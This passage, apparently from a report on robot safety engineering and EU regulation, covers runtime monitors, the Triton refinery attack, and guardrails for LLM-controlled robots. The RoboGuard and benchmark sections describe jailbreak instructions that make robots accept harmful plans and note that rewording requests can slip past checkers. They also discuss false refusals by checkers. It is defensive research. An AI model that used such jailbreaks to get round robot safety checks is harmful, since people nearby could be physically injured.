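The monitor could resist the false commands because the network never controlled the motors directly. A hypervisor, a program that divides one chip into separate virtual computers, kept the network on one side and the lidar, monitor and motor controls on the other. Only the network's side had internet access. This would not protect against an intruder who broke through the hypervisor or shone a laser at the lidar, the only sensor the monitor relied on.

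It also made the device somewhat less useful. The corridor was about two metres wide, and wide safety zones at the sides would have caused many unnecessary stops. The team therefore made the side zones smaller, on the assumption that the network would keep to its normal speed limit of 1 m/s. An attack that raises the speed undermines that assumption.

In a second test, the network balanced a pendulum upright. The monitor calculated an instability index that was near 0 when the pendulum was balanced and reached 1 at the edge of the region from which the safe controller could recover. It switched to the safe controller at 1 and back only below 0.1, to avoid rapid switching between the two. It also checked whether the network's commands arrived on time. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 milliseconds, barely within the 4-millisecond limit. A backup that also takes over after a missed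 deadline protects against an AI that has crashed or is overloaded, as well as one that gives wrong commands.

The calculation that triggers the switch can also be wrong. A single bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check, so a stricter monitor would predict one step ahead. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because the timing was tight and because no single command had that effect in their experiments.

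### When no simple backup exists

Keeping several aircraft apart is harder to analyse than braking. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

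In the traditional design, once the backup takes over, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to retrain the neural network after a mistake and return control to it. This makes the machine more useful, but the retrained network may have new faults, so the machine still needs the monitor.

Some machines also lack a simple measure of how close they are to danger. Engineers can train a model to give each state a danger score that should not rise on average. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tests whether the score still behaves that way in use. After each step, the monitor multiplies a running total by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the score and λ sets the sensitivity. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α. As long as the score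 remains valid, the chance of a false alarm during a run is at most α.

With α = 5%, the alarm goes off at a total of 20. A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day could have up to five false alarms a day. Setting α to 0.1% would allow at most one every ten days on average, but the total would have to be 50 times as high before the monitor reacted to a real problem. In a test on a vision-language-action model, the monitor and a preset intervention reduced unsafe runs and added 0.43 milliseconds per step. The monitor can't replace the scanner, because an alarm means the score has lost its statistical support, not that a collision is coming.

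Monitors based on large AI models also cannot be relied on to react in time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that these monitors run about once a second. The hospital robot travels 1.5 metres in that time. The paper warns that the time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision the monitor was meant to prevent.

Simplex is an old idea, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on it because realistic systems with learned parts cannot yet be completely verified.

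### Commands, updates and networks

A robot that verifies the sender of each command can reject forged ones, and if the commands are numbered, it can also reject a replayed recording of an old one. Neither measure stops a command sent from a hijacked control desk or by an operator who pressed the wrong button, because those commands are correctly signed.

The signature on an update shows who released the software but doesn't show that it works. If the manufacturer signs a faulty model, every robot in the fleet will accept it. An intruder who steals the signing key can sign malicious software that the robots will also accept, so the key should be kept on a device with no network connection. This slows down urgent fixes because someone has to fetch the device to sign them.

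Separating the robot's safety equipment from the hospital network removes an intruder's easiest route to it, but technicians also lose their easiest way to change its settings. If changing a scanner setting takes a 30-minute visit to each robot, updating a fleet of 50 takes 25 hours, whereas one person could otherwise make the change from a desk. Someone is likely to add a remote connection to avoid those visits.

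### Triton and the refinery's safety controllers

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. These computers were separate from the ones that ran the plant and were designed to shut it down if conditions became dangerous. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) identifies the malware, Triton, as the first publicly reported to target such a system.

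The intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers. They moved from the office network into the plant's operational network. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, citing the security company FireEye, reports that they gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. They tried to reprogram the controllers from that workstation. The refinery had not properly separated the safety network and had left the controllers in a state that allowed reprogramming.

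The attempt caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down. FireEye's investigators found that the controllers had failed a check comparing the program code in their duplicate processors. An indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the intruders caused two such shutdowns between May and September 2017, and that they designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. These claims have not been tested at trial. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, records that the plant stopped for more than a week.

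The shutdown shows the value of a safety system that stops the process when it detects a fault in itself. Engineers usually duplicate processors and compare them to catch random failures, but here the comparison also caught an attack. The controllers might not have stopped a more careful intruder. Jeffries and colleagues note that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that the malware can work.

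The safety system's support staff did not at first recognise the failures as an attack. The refinery called in security specialists only after repeated failures, so for a time the protection depended on the controllers continuing to fail safely.

Jeffries and colleagues recommend keeping the controllers out of programming mode except during legitimate changes. They also recommend protections that intruders can't easily reprogram, such as pressure relief valves and safety logic built from relays (electrically operated switches). A hospital could similarly require a technician to turn a key on the robot before anyone can change the scanner's stopping distance.

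### Checking the AI's plan before the robot moves

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a program that checks a language model's plan before the robot carries it out. First, a second language model uses general safety rules, such as "do not harm humans", and a map of the robot's surroundings to produce precise constraints, for example that the robot must not go to the spot where a person is standing. This model doesn't receive the user's instruction, so a malicious user can't manipulate it directly. An ordinary program then compares the plan with the constraints and rejects any plan that breaks them.

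The mathematical proof for the second stage covers only the constraints that stage receives. If the language model doesn't identify a hammer as a possible weapon, the program will enforce a list that leaves hammers out.

In simulation, an automated method for writing deceptive instructions made the unprotected robot accept harmful plans in 92.3% of attempts. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see its internal constraints and map. In a separate test, preventing the second model from reasoning step by step raised the attackers' success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

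The team repeated the test on a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal. With deceptive instructions, all 35 harmful requests worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard running. Ten tasks can't establish a low false-alarm rate, because a checker that wrongly blocked one safe task in ten would still have a 35% chance of allowing all ten (0.9¹⁰). The 35 requests were five wordings each of seven harmful acts, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of harm.

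A later comparison, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave less encouraging results. It tested six checkers in a household simulator with 300 dangerous instructions, such as ones that would start a fire, and five attack methods. The table shows averages for three of the checkers.

| Checker | Attacks it let through | Attacks that caused the harm |
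|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the request | 40% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, with a camera picture as well | 54% | 29% |
| EMBGuard, reading the request | 33% | 20% |
| EMBGuard, with a camera picture as well | 64% | 32% |
| RoboGuard, reading the plan | 82% | 24% |

RoboGuard let through 82% of attacks but still halved the harm. If it had blocked attacks at random, the harm rate would have fallen only from 47.7% to about 39% (0.82 × 47.7%), so it seems to have blocked mostly the plans that would have worked. It may have performed worse than in the original study because the tasks differed. Ravichandran and colleagues tested a robot that mainly moved around and inspected things, while the simulated household robot could also misuse appliances.

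Giving the checkers a camera picture made them worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the picture dilutes the warning signs in the text.

The other checkers wrongly blocked between 2.7% and 26.8% of safe instructions. A hospital that gives its robots 200 safe instructions a day would have about 5 to 54 of them refused. RoboGuard also made the simulated robot take about 15 times as long. PROTEA, the step-by-step checker for household plans, had a similar problem with false alarms.

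Refusals waste time, and they may also annoy staff into looking for ways round the checker. *CATWAY* (2026) cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. Rewording a request might be enough to get past the checker, since the same paper reports that equivalent wordings can change how often a robot acts by tens of percentage points.

It also criticises existing robot systems for setting thresholds without considering how serious errors would be. If a plan has probability p of causing an injury of severity H, and an unnecessary refusal has severity B, refusing is better when pH > (1 − p)B, or p > B/(B + H). For an injury 1,000 times as severe as an unnecessary refusal, the robot should refuse any plan that is more than about 0.1% likely to cause one. Few language models can estimate such small probabilities reliably. Asking the operator is a useful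 third option if the operator can see what the robot is asking about.

Even a perfect check of the text would not show that the brakes can stop the robot on a wet floor. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend also checking each action against physical limits and keeping hardware safeguards that can block the action while the robot is carrying it out.

### The interface as a protection

An operator can be the last protection, but only with accurate information and a working control. The screen at the hospital desk should always show which mode each robot is in and who can move it. After Triton, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to show operators an alarm whenever the key on a safety controller was in the programming position, and to remove the key and secure it. At the refinery, such an alarm could have warned operators that the controllers could be reprogrammed. But if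 staff leave the key in that position for months, the alarm stays on and people stop noticing it.

The desk should also confirm that the robot has carried out a command. "Stopped, wheel speed zero" is far more useful than "Stop sent", which only means that the operator clicked the button. If the confirmation doesn't appear within half a second, by which time the robot may have moved 75 centimetres, the screen should tell the operator to call someone near the robot. An intruder in the robot's computer could fake the confirmation, so it should come from a separate sensor, just as a mode lamp should be wired to the mode switch and not to the software.

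The argument for these features is stronger than the evidence that they work. The accidents at Nogales and in the Singapore Strait show what can happen when operators lose track of who controls what, but they don't show how many errors a better display would prevent. The *CLARA* user study gives some indirect support for asking operators to clarify vague commands. The surgical robot tests by Bonaci and colleagues give similarly indirect support for letting operators see how the machine actually moves. Neither study tested a mode display.

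People can also start to confirm restarts out of habit. Nesti and colleagues' rover stayed still after a safety stop until a person acknowledged it, giving that person a chance to look for the cause. On the Therac-25, the same kind of pause had become routine for operators. A restart button on the robot itself would at least make someone walk over and look at the floor in front of it.

The emergency stop also has to work without the network, because a networked stop has the same weaknesses as the Vision 60's. A moving robot can't be wired to the hospital desk, so the button has to be on the robot, and the nurses and porters who walk past need to know they are allowed to press it.

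## What do laws and standards require?

From 20 January 2027, a company that sells a new robot in the European Union will have to design it to withstand attacks as well as worn parts. This requirement comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, including factory arms and the hospital robot. It excludes cars, aircraft, machines built specially for the military or police, and household appliances that fall under EU electrical or radio law.

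Manufacturers asked for parts of the EU Machinery Regulation to start later. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but kept the start date of January 2027. *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, an announcement from the Swedish research institute RISE, and *Mähroboter*, a report on robot lawnmowers from the Austrian news outlet Heute, both still gave that date in autumn 2026. Heute adds that the regulation does not affect mowers already in people's gardens.

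### Attackers as a cause the designer must expect

Annex III of the Regulation contains its safety requirements. Control systems must withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption.

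The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software or settings, authorised or not. The log of interventions and safety-software versions must cover five years after each upload. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, its software-based safety systems must also record data about their decisions, and the maker must keep that data for one year. Both records are only for showing a national authority, if it asks, that the machine conforms, and these provisions give an injured worker no right to see them.

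The Regulation doesn't define which attacks are reasonably foreseeable. After *UniBLEed*, a maker would struggle to argue that an attack over Bluetooth was unforeseeable. It is less clear whether a maker must expect someone to hold up a sign that the robot mistakes for an order.

### Controls, displays and the person at the desk

Several requirements seem to address the kinds of problems behind the accidents at Nogales and in the Singapore Strait, although most are general rules for any machine. If one control does several things, the machine must clearly display which action it will perform and, where necessary, require confirmation. When there are several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except stop controls. Remote-controlled mobile machines may respond only to the intended control units, which rules out the hidden second operator on the Vision 60.

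Under the Regulation, the information an operator needs must be unambiguous and must not overload them. Designers must minimise strain on the operator, partly by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which Bainbridge considered beyond most people. But the Regulation sets no limit on alarms per hour and prescribes no display test with operators.

The rules for remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines are stricter. The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders. It must not operate unless the supervisory function is active.

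These rules fit the hospital robot badly. Its operator suggests ways around a parked bed, which is not one of the three permitted actions. The supervisor may use those actions only when they can see the machine and its protective devices are working. Read literally, that would disable the remote stop when the camera freezes, which is very unlikely to be the intention.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

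The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU regulation, covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, even if they cannot injure anyone. Cars and medical devices have their own rules. According to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers will have to assess security risks, deal with vulnerabilities and provide security updates throughout a support period. These duties apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027.

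The reporting duty took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026), and it covers products sold before then. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw has 24 hours to send a warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. According to ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the final report is due in 14 days for an exploited flaw and a month for a severe incident, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

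A flaw that researchers find in good faith doesn't normally trigger this duty, so the maker of a robot that any stranger could steer would have nothing to report under the Act until somebody attacked one. The Machinery Regulation partly fills that gap. If a maker has reason to believe that a machine sold under the Regulation breaks the safety requirements, it must correct, withdraw or recall the machine. If the machine puts people at risk, the maker must also inform the authorities immediately.

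### Who checks a machine with a learned model?

Under the Machinery Regulation, most makers assess their own products' compliance. An outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", but in a complete machine that body examines only the systems with this behaviour. A maker can assess its own person detectors and safety logic units if it follows harmonised standards (those the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law) that cover all the relevant requirements.

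The hospital robot's language model chooses every movement, but the robot's scanner can stop the motors. If the scanner follows fixed rules, nobody outside the company has to examine the model. Not requiring an outside examination is reasonable as long as the scanner can prevent every dangerous movement, but the scanner gives weaker protection against a dropped load or a sharp tool.

The July 2026 amendment does not close this gap. The *AI Act*, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied directly to high-risk machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that the EU moved the technical requirements into machinery law instead. The European Commission must write these requirements, which are to apply by 2 August 2028.

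They will cover only machines that use AI as a safety component and already fall into a category subject to outside assessment. This includes machines whose makers can avoid that assessment by following standards. The UK government expects few current machines to qualify, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. The Machinery Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland.

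### Robots, cars and medical devices

Other sectors divide the work differently.

| Rules | Are safety and security assessed together? | Who checks | Is the operator interface covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, for attacks that could create a hazard | Usually the maker | Yes, in general terms |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, it concerns security | Usually the maker | No |
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Partly, where an attack could affect safety | The maker or installer, unless a law or customer requires someone else | Yes: modes, handheld controls and stops |
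| UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434, beside ISO 26262, road vehicles | Separately, with information passing between the teams | A government approval authority for Regulation 155 | Hardly |
| US medical device rules | Separately, but with links | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for devices that need its permission | Yes, with user tests |

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to show that it manages cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. The approval authority certifies that management system for up to three years and also assesses each vehicle type. ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering work, which includes rating possible damage such as injury. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning electronics. It considers whether a driver could still control the car, but it isn't a standard for designing displays. The United States does not apply Regulation 155, and carmakers there certify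 their own vehicles.

Since 2023, US law has required medical devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for handling new vulnerabilities and a list of software components. The FDA's human-factors guidance goes further than the Machinery Regulation by recommending tests with at least 15 people from each group of users. Such a test has a 79% chance of revealing a mistake that one user in ten makes (1 − 0.9¹⁵), but only a 14% chance if one user in 100 makes it, so it would probably miss a rare mistake even if that mistake could be fatal.

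### A humanoid for a European warehouse

Suppose a company outside the EU sells a humanoid robot to a warehouse in Rotterdam in 2027. The robot lifts boxes, takes spoken instructions and has a remote supervisor. The rules that apply depend on when that particular robot enters the EU market.

| Date in 2027 | Machine safety | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 January | The old Machinery Directive | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents |
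| 20 January to 10 December | Machinery Regulation | The same reports |
| From 11 December | Machinery Regulation | All duties, including security updates |

For a sale in June, the maker must produce a technical file, instructions and a declaration that the robot meets the law. It must keep the file and the declaration for at least ten years. The company that imports the robot must check that the maker has produced these documents.

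| What the maker must document | What remains open for a humanoid |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment, the protective measures and the remaining risks | Which attacks count as foreseeable, and how much protection is "adequate" |
| The abilities and limits of a system whose safety depends on sensor data, and how the maker developed and tested it | How many tests are enough for a robot that accepts any spoken request |
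| Test results, and safety-related source code or logic if an authority needs it | What an inspector could learn from the code of a neural network |
| Instructions on training, accidents and the conditions in which the robot stays stable | What workers should do when it starts to fall |
| One declaration of conformity covering all the EU laws that require one | Whether the maker may sign without an outside assessment |

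The last question depends partly on the word "self-evolving", which is not in the Regulation's list of definitions. A model that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but a maker could argue that a model trained once and then frozen does not. That argument matters only if the model performs a safety function.

A robot with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". An engineer can draw the movement space on a floor plan, but the task is harder to define if the robot is sold as able to do whatever a worker asks.

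### A machine that falls when it stops

Machinery must be stable enough not to fall over, and a power failure must not make any moving part fall. A humanoid can't fully satisfy either requirement, because it stays upright only while its motors work. If a 41-kilogram humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops 60 centimetres, the fall releases about 240 joules, the same as the robot's kinetic energy when it moves at 3.4 metres per second.

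The Regulation allows some flexibility for such machines. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger a protective movement, so the robot could kneel before it cuts the power. Where the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the maker must come as close as possible, but nobody has settled how close is enough. A maker could keep workers out of falling distance, but that would remove much of the benefit of a robot that fits into spaces built for people.

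ISO 10218 suits a robot arm on a stable base better than a robot on two legs. In 2025, ISO started work on ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance. Until it is finished, each maker has to develop its own safety argument about falls, and warehouse operators will find it hard to compare those arguments.

### Remote operators of driverless vehicles

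The Machinery Regulation excludes cars, so its limits on remote supervisors do not apply to robotaxis. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to propose a manoeuvre and supply the data a human supervisor needs to approve it. If an ordered manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and bring itself into a state of minimal risk.

Under that arrangement, the Waymo car in Austin would have had to send a query about driving past the bus rather than about what the bus was. The United States has no comparable federal rule for remote staff, though Senator Markey's planned legislation would begin to create one.

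### Approving a model that keeps changing

Retesting a learned model after every update takes a lot of work. Showing with 95% confidence that a person detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Repeating the test for 12 updates a year would take about 360,000 encounters.

The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but it defines this as only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A planned update to a robot's whole model would not count, however much the robot's movements changed. The manufacturer must still correct a robot that no longer meets the safety requirements, but the manufacturer may be the only one to judge whether the robot meets them.

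The FDA lets a device maker submit a plan in advance that describes which changes the maker will make to a model and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, changes within it need no new application. The maker must still do the testing, and the plan can cover only changes that can be described beforehand.

### The makers' objections

European machine builders object to the risk of inconsistent application as well as the cost. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint statement by makers' associations, warns that people may interpret and apply some requirements differently because these have to align with other new laws. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the makers wanted to delay the main security requirements until the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies in December 2027, to avoid doing the work twice. They also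 wanted at least 24 more months for the AI provisions.

The EU partly accepted the argument about AI and moved machinery out of the *AI Act*'s direct technical requirements to prevent "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement", in words quoted by EUROGIP. It kept the January date for security. That seems right for machines that can hurt people, because a delay would have allowed almost 11 more months of sales without an explicit duty to resist attacks. Supporters of the Cyber Resilience Act can also answer the objection about duplication, because the Act replaces requirements that used to differ between member states, according to Mondaq.

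The makers have a stronger case when they complain about missing standards. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft standard EN 50742, is meant to show how to protect a machine against corruption. According to IBF Solutions, it had reached its final draft in 2026 but had not yet been published. It does not cover the safety of control systems. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* reports that the standards that would let makers of certain "important" products check their own compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act are also missing.

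Manufacturers can't wait for future rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises companies to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to take account of the state of science and technology. A large robot company can pay specialists to do this, but it is harder for a small supplier of motor controllers, which may have to secure a part before it knows whether the buyer will put it in a conveyor belt or a humanoid robot.
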